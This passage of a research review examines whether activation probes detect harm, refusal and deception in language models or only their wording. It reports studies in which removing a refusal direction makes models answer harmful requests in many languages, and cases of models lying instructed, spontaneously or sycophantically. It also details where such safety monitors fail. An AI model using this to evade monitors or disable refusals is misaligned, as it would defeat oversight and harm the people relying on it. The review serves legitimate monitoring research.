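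But similar steering effects don't require similar vectors. The earliest "evil" vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract came from very early in training. They had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vector but could still steer the finished model. The researchers also report that the three kinds of text brought out different facets of the trait. In the texts used to extract the vectors, the model often did harm as a means to an end, but rarely out of wounded pride or for an ideal. A detector built from such texts might miss a model that does harm because it believes it is doing good.

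The description of Alex comes closer to a definition than anything in the emotion study, but the vector still comes from the text that the model writes afterwards. The original method doesn't require giving the model under study the one-sentence description, because another model has already turned it into prompts. Neither method uses the model's state at the end of a definition. Testing this would take little extra work. The model would read definitions of the 171 emotions and of each trait, and researchers would record its state at the end of each one and check whether the existing vectors rank the right concept first. The definitions would need to avoid the emotion words and their synonyms, as the stories did.

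## Harm: whether detectors respond to the meaning or the wording

The emotion researchers took care to keep the emotion words out of their stories. Developers of harm detectors have often been less careful. They usually take harmful requests from one public collection and harmless requests from another, and the two collections differ in wording as well as in harm. A probe that separates them may have learned to detect HARM, or only the wording typical of one collection.

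Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that the harm-detection probes they trained responded mostly to wording rather than meaning.

### New collections of requests

The researchers recorded each model's last-layer state at the last token of each request. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, on these states. Accuracy was above 98% for every model when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests.

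They then tested the probes on three new datasets. Dolly contains ordinary harmless requests, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones. The table shows the probes' accuracy for two sizes of Llama 3.1. The harmless training examples always came from the Alpaca dataset.

| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
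| 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Each new collection contains only one kind of request, so 15.2% on AdvBench means the probe missed 84.8% of the harmful requests. A badly placed threshold could cause that even if the probe's direction were right. The first probe in the table flagged 41.7% of AdvBench but only 14.0% of Dolly, so it still had some ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones. The last probe's results are harder to explain by the threshold alone, because it flagged 5.4% of the harmless requests in Dolly and only 0.4% of the harmful ones in AdvBench.

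For comparison, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short sequences of words. These scored between 84% and 100% on familiar data, and usually above 95%, so a detector can do well on this kind of test without any information about meaning. A probe on the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has barely begun to combine words, also reached 97.9% on familiar data.

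### When meaning and wording disagree

These results show only that a probe could rely on wording. To test whether it does, the researchers used GPT-4o to write harmless requests that sound harmful. It replaced the harmful content of each request but kept the sentence pattern and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The researchers also told it to use similar-sounding words, which made some results odd ("launder money" became "lauder clothes").

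The probe for Llama 3.1 8B was 99.5% accurate on the original AdvBench and Alpaca requests and 20.6% accurate on the altered AdvBench requests. The altered requests are all harmless, so the probe wrongly flagged nearly four out of five as harmful. Across three models and four collections, accuracy on altered requests was between 8% and 37%.

GPT-4o then reworded the altered requests without changing their harmless meaning, and the probe's accuracy for the same Llama model rose to 96.0%. The probe had flagged or passed much the same content depending on sentence structure.

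Alarming words cause false alarms too. XSTest includes harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless questions. But a probe trained on AdvBench in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) flagged only 12% of them and separated them from XSTest's harmful questions with an AUROC of 0.79.

The tests differ in whether their requests are harmful and whether they sound harmful. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, except those for XSTest, which cover several models.

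| | Sounds harmful | Sounds harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Original AdvBench requests: 99.5% correct, counted together with Alpaca | No test |
| **Harmless** | Altered AdvBench requests: 20.6% correct; XSTest: 20% to 60% correct | Reworded AdvBench requests: 96.0% correct |

A standard test uses only the top left and bottom right cells, where a detector of meaning and a detector of wording give the same answers. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Wang, Wei and colleagues filled in the bottom left cell. They reworded only harmless requests, so the top right cell, which holds harmful requests in ordinary wording, stayed empty. That cell probably matters most to someone running a monitor, because a person who wants help with something harmful and suspects a detector is running has good reason to make the request sound ordinary.

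### Why the fault lies with the probe and its training data

None of this shows that the models fail to represent harm. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. Nobody had trained them on these datasets' labels, so they could not have learned which phrasing went with which label. Still, the test used only Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, where spotting alarming words is often enough to answer correctly. Asking the models about the altered requests would have been more informative.

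The researchers also plotted the states in two dimensions and found the harmful requests mixed with their altered versions. They conclude that structure affects the states more than meaning does. But as in the toy model, a probe can separate two concepts perfectly even when most of the variation comes from form.

In the detectors' training data, harmful meaning always came with harmful-sounding wording, which explains the failure without any defect in the model. Changing the classifier, the layer, or the stage of the model's training made little difference, as one would expect if the examples caused the failure. Wang, Wei and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. Training the same probe on different examples can show which explanation is right.

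*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) did this for a related problem, detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The researchers paired many of the attacks in the training data with a harmless example that had the same position and surrounding text, and added harmless requests with the same formatting as the attacks. The classifier's false alarm rate on such matched examples fell from 59% to 17% (medians over six models), and in applications absent from training it fell from 39% to 6%. But in those new applications, detection of plain injections also fell, from 89% to 58%.

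So better examples can remove most of the false alarms without changing the model, at least for injections. They don't guarantee that the probe will recognise an attack that looks different from the training attacks.

### Harm in everyday words

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built a large dataset that includes the missing kind of request. They had noticed that on some publicly available safety datasets, probes came close to their best possible score after 32 labelled examples, and that word counts alone could predict the labels.

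They had Claude rewrite harmful requests from 31 public sources the way a real person might type them, each with a harmless twin that kept as many of the words as possible. A request about counterfeiting became "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home". In its twin, "stage money" replaced "twenty pound". When a word kept appearing only in harmful requests or only in harmless ones, later pairs used it in the other kind, so that no single word would reveal whether a request was harmful. This produced over a million requests. Related datasets put the same pairs inside jailbreak prompts, which pressure a model to comply, or inside documents that an agent reads.

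Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With enough labels, the error on each of their tasks roughly followed

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and A and α depend on the task and the family of models. They give the fullest figures for true and false statements. There, error fell from 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion, and each doubling in size cut it by about 14%. The smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, while the largest needed about 240. The same kind of curve fits the harm data.

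With ordinary collections, by contrast, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse on new requests than the probe for the 8-billion-parameter one. Harm does seem easier to detect in larger models once the wording no longer reveals the label. However, Wu and Wei trained and tested on requests built the same way, so their results are evidence that a probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but not that it would still work when harm is expressed differently.

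Each example in another of their datasets combines a piece of content with a policy clause that defines one category of harm, and the question is whether the content violates the clause. The two examples in a pair have the same content but different clauses, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising harmful content. Here too, error fell as models grew, though less regularly, perhaps because the labels are less reliable. A probe could still do well by matching topics, for example by detecting that the clause and the content both concern weapons. Because the model has processed both the clause and the content before the probe is applied, the experiment can't show whether the definition alone produces a state like the one the content produces.

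No published study appears to have compared a model's states for harm that a text names, defines and describes in other words.

### Asking the model before reading its state

A developer can also try to bring out the relevant information by adding an instruction to the input. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 collections of jailbreaks, injections and ordinary chat, and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training. Just before taking the reading, they appended a short instruction to the user's message. In one version, they asked the model to classify the input as "malicious" or "benign". In another, they asked it to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining what the letters meant.

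The meaningless labels worked almost as well as the meaningful ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC rose by 3.8 points with "malicious" and "benign" and by 3.6 points with "A" and "B". In Gemma 4 12B, the gains were 3.2 and 2.7 points. An unrelated fact about the ocean gave no benefit in Llama and a smaller one in Gemma. David and Fomin conclude that the ranking improves because the model is asked to classify. Naming the concept helped further only when they set the threshold to allow just 1% false alarms.

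Naming the concept matters surprisingly little, perhaps because harm is the most obvious way to divide such inputs in two. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harm itself, and the instruction they add is itself a wording pattern.

Without an added instruction, their probes transferred between sources with an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.74 without the instruction and 0.93 with it. They trained their probes on many collections, while *False Sense of Security* used two, and AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Part of the collapse in that paper therefore probably came from narrow training data and misplaced thresholds.

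### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests might also detect that the model is about to refuse, because harm and refusal go together in most of the training examples as closely as harm and wording do.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. A chat program adds a few formatting tokens after the user's message, and they compared the model's states before and after these tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Taking the difference between the group means at each position gives a harmfulness direction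 and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two is only about 0.1.

Adding either direction to a harmless instruction makes the model refuse, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore followed each instruction with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and asked for the answer "Certainly" or "No". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the outcome with two instructions:

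| Instruction | Usual answer | Change to the states | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

The most informative result is in the last row, where adding the refusal direction made the model deny that the instruction was harmful. If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model more certain that the instruction was harmful. In a discussion of Zhao and colleagues' post about the paper, a reader objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The reply concedes that the direction may simply promote words of refusal, and that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what it does.

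It therefore matters where a monitor reads the model's states. A detector based on the harmfulness states of the model Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for moderation. Further training that made a model accept harmful instructions left its harmfulness states largely unchanged. A detector that had learned refusal would probably have failed once the model stopped refusing.

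"Harmful" may also be too broad a category for one direction to represent. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more across types of risk than refusal directions do. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* likewise finds that types of harm share a region of the state space but not a single direction. A detector trained on requests about weapons might therefore be weaker on fraud, even with perfectly matched wording.

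Moral judgement also seems to be separate from refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the direction for refusing a request with the direction for disapproving of a scenario in OLMo-3 7B, and found a cosine of 0.10 between them. Removing the refusal direction ended the refusals but hardly affected the model's moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson also copied parts of the model's states between 42 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. Refusal depended on a narrow signal for harm, and copying broader moral content added little. In the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, refusal did depend on broader moral content, so the OLMo result doesn't hold for all models.

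### One refusal direction in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a refusal direction survives translation, much as Dumas and colleagues had for concepts such as BOOK. They machine-translated harmful requests from AdvBench and two similar collections, and harmless ones from Alpaca, into 13 languages. For each language, they computed the difference between the model's mean state on 128 harmful requests it tended to refuse and its mean state on 128 harmless ones. They took these states from the formatting tokens after the request, so this is a refusal direction in Zhao and colleagues' sense.

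They then removed the English direction from the model's states and counted how many of 572 harmful requests in each language the model answered. The number rose substantially in every language and every model. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Removing any of them led models to answer around 90% or more of the harmful requests, including in languages where they normally refused. Adding a direction lowered the rate, often to zero.

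Yoruba, a West African language in which the models already seldom refused harmful requests, was the exception. Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B lowered the share it answered in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, a much weaker effect than in the other languages.

The directions also had high cosine similarity with one another, so both the geometry and the effect on behaviour carried over between languages. This is stronger evidence of a common direction than most of the experiments on names and descriptions provide. But refusal is a behaviour, and the model may refuse in the same way however it recognised the harm.

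### Languages in which models rarely refuse

If the refusal direction is the same across languages, something else must explain why models answer more harmful requests in some languages than in others. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the states for harmful and harmless requests are less distinct in languages other than English. They measure this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German.

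But their figures don't fit this explanation well. The silhouette score for Yoruba was 0.32, higher than for German, yet Llama answered only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German. A silhouette score uses the whole state, so it can be low even when one direction separates the groups almost perfectly.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended the translated data to 23 languages and sorted them by how much text each has on the web. Averaged over three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in the ten languages with the most text to 43.9% in the six with the least, which include Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. The researchers built a single direction from the ten languages with the most text and used it unchanged on the others. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85 in most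 languages, including some where the model seldom refused.

Harmful requests in the least-resourced languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests in English or German, so many fell short of the range that normally leads to refusal. A detector with a threshold set on well-resourced languages can miss harmful requests in other languages for the same reason. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold.

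Aziz and colleagues also used a classifier to decide when to strengthen the direction and when to remove it. With 32 examples of each kind per language, this raised refusal of harmful requests in the six languages to 67.2%, with 12.7% of harmless requests also refused. About two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures were requests that the classifier correctly flagged but Qwen still answered after the direction was strengthened.

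They call this a harmfulness direction, but they read it at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal is represented. Removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen, so it probably mixes harmfulness with refusal.

More seriously, the translated data keep the flaw that Wang, Wei and colleagues found in the English originals. The harmful requests still come mainly from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Translating "How to make a bomb" changes the words but largely keeps the sentence's form. An AUROC of 0.85 in Khmer therefore rules out a dependence on English words, but not on the typical form of a harmful test question. Translating the altered requests as well would settle this and take little extra work. Tests on two other multilingual collections are mildly reassuring. The best classifier for Gemma reached 93% and 90% accuracy on them,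 averaged over the two classes, though the one for Llama reached only 77% and 71%.

### Directions that work one way only

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the refusal experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model answered 4.9% of the harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Where the rate is already 92%, even a perfect direction can raise it by only eight points. Ivanova therefore used a normalised effect,

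Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

where c is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A value of 1 means that removing the direction ended all remaining refusals, and 0 means that it changed nothing. The values below follow from Ivanova's rates.

| Source of the direction | Tested on English | Tested on Belarusian | Tested on Bashkir | Tested on Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
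| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction works in all four languages, but the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English and increases refusals in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages where the model seldom refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That seems slightly too strong for Tajik, since removing the Tajik direction raised the rate in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%.

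The asymmetry makes sense if these are refusal directions, because one can't extract a good direction for refusal from requests that the model doesn't refuse. The model may still recognise harm in Bashkir, and a detector for Bashkir might do better with a direction from English and a threshold set using a few Bashkir examples.

The similarity between languages also depends on the layer. The cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01 at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted them, but the two were most alike around layers 35 to 40. All these results come from one model and from machine translations that Ivanova could check only partly, least of all for Bashkir, so some of the harmful requests may have lost their meaning in translation.

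## Truth and deception: reworded, instructed and carried out

A harm detector can look for harmful content in a request, but a lie often contains nothing unusual. "I do not know the answer" is honest from one model and a lie from another, so the text alone isn't enough to tell which it is. Researchers have mostly trained probes to separate a model's internal states for true statements from its states for false ones, hoping that the same probes will detect when the model outputs something it represents as false.

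### Rewording true and false statements

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well the separation between true and false survives a change of wording. They altered the statements in four datasets in several ways:

- **Noise.** They added typos or stray punctuation, in increasing amounts.
- **Negation.** They negated each statement, which reverses whether it is true.
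- **Word order.** They rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- **Translation.** A machine translated the statements into French and Spanish.

They trained and tested a new probe on each altered version, so the experiment measures separability, whereas most of the work on lies measures transfer.

To compare such different alterations on one scale, they used perplexity, which is higher the less a model expects a text. For a text of N tokens u_1 to u_N,

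PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln P(u_i | u_1, …, u_(i−1)) )

Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to the probes' AUROC against perplexity. On simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or more and declined with a slope of −0.43 for linear probes and −0.46 for non-linear ones. When they asked the model itself whether each statement was true, the slope was steeper, at −0.64. Scores fell on all four datasets, most steeply on MMLU, a collection of exam questions (−1.76). Among the models, Llama 3.1 70B declined the most (−1.53) and the small Gemma-3 4B the least (−0.07). The slopes are better for ranking than as absolute sizes, because they are described as standardised, but a fully standardised slope with a single predictor can't fall below −1.

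Some of this loss may occur because the rewording obscures what the statement means. A typo in a city's name can make a statement about that city unreadable, and a model shouldn't be expected to know whether an unreadable statement is true. Translation gives better evidence, because it didn't measurably raise perplexity but still reduced separation more than perplexity would predict. Negation had no effect on the non-linear probes. Earlier researchers found that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones, so the same rewording can make a trained probe fail while leaving the information intact.

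Haller and colleagues didn't test ordinary paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a mild form of paraphrase. A probe trained on answers to some questions scored 0.926 on answers to other questions with phrases such as "Simply put" added at the start. The rest of each answer was unchanged, so the test shows only that the probe still works when an opening phrase is added.

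Zolfaghari (2026) got a much worse result in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers. Probes could tell the "honest" version's states from the "dishonest" version's almost perfectly, but their AUROC dropped to near chance on paraphrased questions.

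This set-up can't show how a model represents dishonesty. Nothing indicates that the second version still represents the right answer while it gives the wrong one, and Zolfaghari doesn't claim that it does. The probe also compares two sets of weights, whereas a monitor has to compare two answers from the same model. In a control experiment, the extra training alone left a trace that probes could detect with an AUROC of 0.99 or more from the first layer, whatever the training data contained. Zolfaghari judges this trace to be mostly separate from the signal for wrong answers. The experiment does show that testing a probe on new topics isn't enough, because it may still fail on new wordings. In four of the five models, the direction worked almost as well on exam questions from other subjects but failed on reworded questions.

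### A word, an instruction and an act

Deception can enter a model's processing when the text contains the word, when the prompt tells the model to deceive someone, or when the model deceives without being told to because the situation rewards it. Monitors are meant to detect the third case, but most of their training data come from the second, because an instruction to lie already provides the label.

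Very few detectors rely on the word, and the one closest to doing so works badly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe from the single question "Are you being deceptive?" by subtracting the state at one answer, "No", from the state at the other, "Yes". They reversed its sign after finding that it worked better that way round. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried it on Llama 3.3 70B's false statements in the role of characters such as a flat-earther. It scored 0.196, so it mostly ranked the false answers as the more truthful ones. One question is a thin basis for a direction, of course. Still, this is the nearest thing to a test of whether naming deception gives a detector for carrying it out, and the answer was no. (Sparse latents labelled "deception" were mostly inactive during lies too.)

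The word is more useful as a cue. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) follow each of a model's answers with a question about whether it lied, and train a probe on the model's internal state at its yes-or-no reply. Asking whether the answer was "honest" or "truthful" instead lowered the median balanced accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.79. They trained a separate probe for each question, so the result doesn't show that a probe transfers from one word to another. It suggests that the question helps by making the model assess its own answer, and that several words can do this. Similarly, meaningless labels worked almost as well as "malicious" and "benign" for detecting harm.

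### How the wording of an instruction changes the probe

The standard way to train a deception probe is with pairs of instructions. One prompt tells the model to "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researcher then supplies the same factual sentence as the model's reply to both prompts. Since the replies are identical, the probe can learn only what the instruction changes.

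Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) wrote 57 new pairs of this kind for *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Of these, 23 came from a list of types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and included seven controls without deception. The other 34 varied how the prompt distinguished honest from dishonest. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

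They then tested the probes on ten datasets of lies that the models had produced themselves:

| Instructions used to train the probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard pair | 0.689 |
| Best pair on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type of deception for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on a dataset in which models come under pressure to contradict facts they have learned. The standard probe scored 0.374, and a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

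Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception comes in several kinds and that developers should match the probe to the kind they are worried about. The last row of the table overstates the benefit of matching, because choosing the best of many probes on the test data produces some gain by luck. Their experiments with synthetic data do suggest that matching helps when the type of lie is known beforehand. Some of the gain may also come from the probe matching the scenario's form rather than a special kind of lying, since a prompt about pressure and a test scenario about pressure share a setting. Even the matched probes did far worse than probes trained on the test datasets themselves. Those reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the lies were easy to separate from the honest answers given labelled examples of both.

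### Lies that nobody ordered

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and spontaneous lies in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt stated a fact and asked about it. Luikham told the model to be honest or to deceive in half of the experiment, and gave it only an incentive to deceive in the other half, where a second model judged whether it had deceived. In both halves, the lies were either fabrications or omissions.

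The deception directions from the two settings had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, far above the 0.011 expected by chance. Probes carried over as well, though better in one direction:

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
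| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them can easily find the more obvious traces of instructed lies. I put more weight on a simpler explanation. The prompt for every instructed lie contains an instruction to lie, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. In the spontaneous setting, honest and deceptive answers both follow prompts with an incentive, so a probe can't use that shortcut.

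The transfer failed when a probe also had to classify the type of lie. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly classified 99.5% of the spontaneous honest answers, but only 39% of the omissions and 16% of the fabrications. Guessing among the three options would get 33%.

Steering also worked across the settings, so the shared part affects the model's behavior as well as being detectable. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to spontaneous prompts raised the judge's deception score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 45.9. The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt, even though a probe there could hardly tell whether the model was about to deceive spontaneously (an AUROC of 0.604).

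Luikham's result is fairly encouraging, though it comes from one model and artificial scenarios. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a less encouraging one. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.94 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 in a 70-billion-parameter one, but more than nine in ten of the test lies followed an instruction to lie. At the threshold used, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. A high overall score on mixed lies can therefore hide an almost complete failure on spontaneous lies, which matter most.

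### Which kinds of truth go together

Lies differ in what they are about as well as in why the model tells them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues began with five kinds of truth:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
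- **Ethical:** "I told the jury the correct information", as an example of acceptable conduct.

In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, even though they cover subjects as different as Frodo and boiling water.

The pattern did not hold on two further datasets, where probes trained on the plain kinds of truth scored around 0.55. The first dataset covered sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a certain answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a lie. In the second dataset, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. They reasoned that the user would then expect falsehoods, so they labelled the true statements as lies.

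In the opposite direction, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on plain truth, far below chance. The labels explain much of this, because false statements in that training set are labeled "honest". A probe that tracked literal falsehood would fit the training data and then score plain false statements as more honest than plain true ones. So this result is poor evidence that the model has a separate representation of truth.

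When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. They take this as proof that the model has general truth directions, which the narrower training sets did not reveal. The toy model gives a reason for caution, since a probe trained on both forms worked on each even though the two forms shared no concept direction. Ying and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a general direction is a blend of specific ones.

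Two of their experiments fit that possibility. First, they repeatedly found a direction that worked for all the datasets and removed it from the states. After several rounds, probes trained on a single kind of truth still did well on that kind but fell to near chance on the rest. Second, they steered Llama 3.1 8B while it answered factual questions. Most of the specific directions increased its preference for the right answer over a wrong one, by 0.05 nats on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours the directions made from facts.

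They also show why an ordinary cosine can mislead in this debate. A model's states vary a lot along some dimensions and hardly at all along thousands of others, and a probe's weights on the latter don't affect its decisions. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine between two probes w_A and w_B by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σ w_B) / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

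This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. So two deception probes can look nearly unrelated by ordinary cosine and still make the same decisions. But the weighted cosine can't predict transfer to an unknown kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe for that kind.

Training two Llama models to be helpful assistants apparently made them represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on factual, logical, definitional and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both models. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

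### Probes that detect the template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports perfect transfer between topics. A probe trained on lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0. However, every lie followed a role-play prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma concedes that the probe may have learned the template. The experiment could not have revealed this, because the template changed with the label in every topic.

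Jayabahu studied the same weakness in a game where the true answer can differ from the expected one. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train a Gemma 2 9B model until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, an almost perfect reversal. The probe may have been tracking the expected answer, because with allies the true bit is always the one the model is supposed to report. The reversal therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000.

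The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the model only had to retain it. Jayabahu's comparison of two probes on one wording of the prompt is harder to discount. One probe was trained on that wording and the other on a different wording. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals they scored 0.080 and 0.986. A developer could not have chosen between them by testing on honest conversations.

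### Role-play and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for such confounds in eight published probes. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from the ordinary assistant and half from the model playing one of 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a medieval physician or a Party member from *1984*. They count a character's false answers as lies because the assistant would answer differently out of character. They justify this practically, since the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role, though one can reasonably object that an actor isn't lying.

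Most of the probes did well at first. But the character prompt came only with false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore put the assistant's truthful answers after the character prompt as well. They also built a test in which the truth conflicts with obedience. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe must rank "(13)", which is right but breaks the rule, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The results for Llama 3.3 70B include a new probe of their own, in the last row:

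| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | All answers after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Short role-play stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
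| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most informative. The new probe differs from the one above it mainly in its added examples, in which the prompt orders the model to answer a question wrongly, so giving the right answer means disobeying. It also has one extra topic, chemical symbols. These additions raised the score on the last test from 0.105 to 1.000. That perfect score is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the examples to break the link between truth and obedience. The improvement on the characters is better evidence, because they played no part in the training.

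A probe can pass such tests and still be affected by other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on this test and on two similar ones, for how likely an answer is and for what a character privately believes. It still scored 0.171 when all the answers followed the character prompt. Some other confound must have caused the low score, and nobody has identified it.

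### The same sentence, honest and dishonest

The strictest control compares lies and honest replies that use the same words. Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies by open models, includes questions about hazardous subjects where a model says it doesn't know the answer although earlier tests show that it does. In other cases the same reply is true because the model doesn't know.

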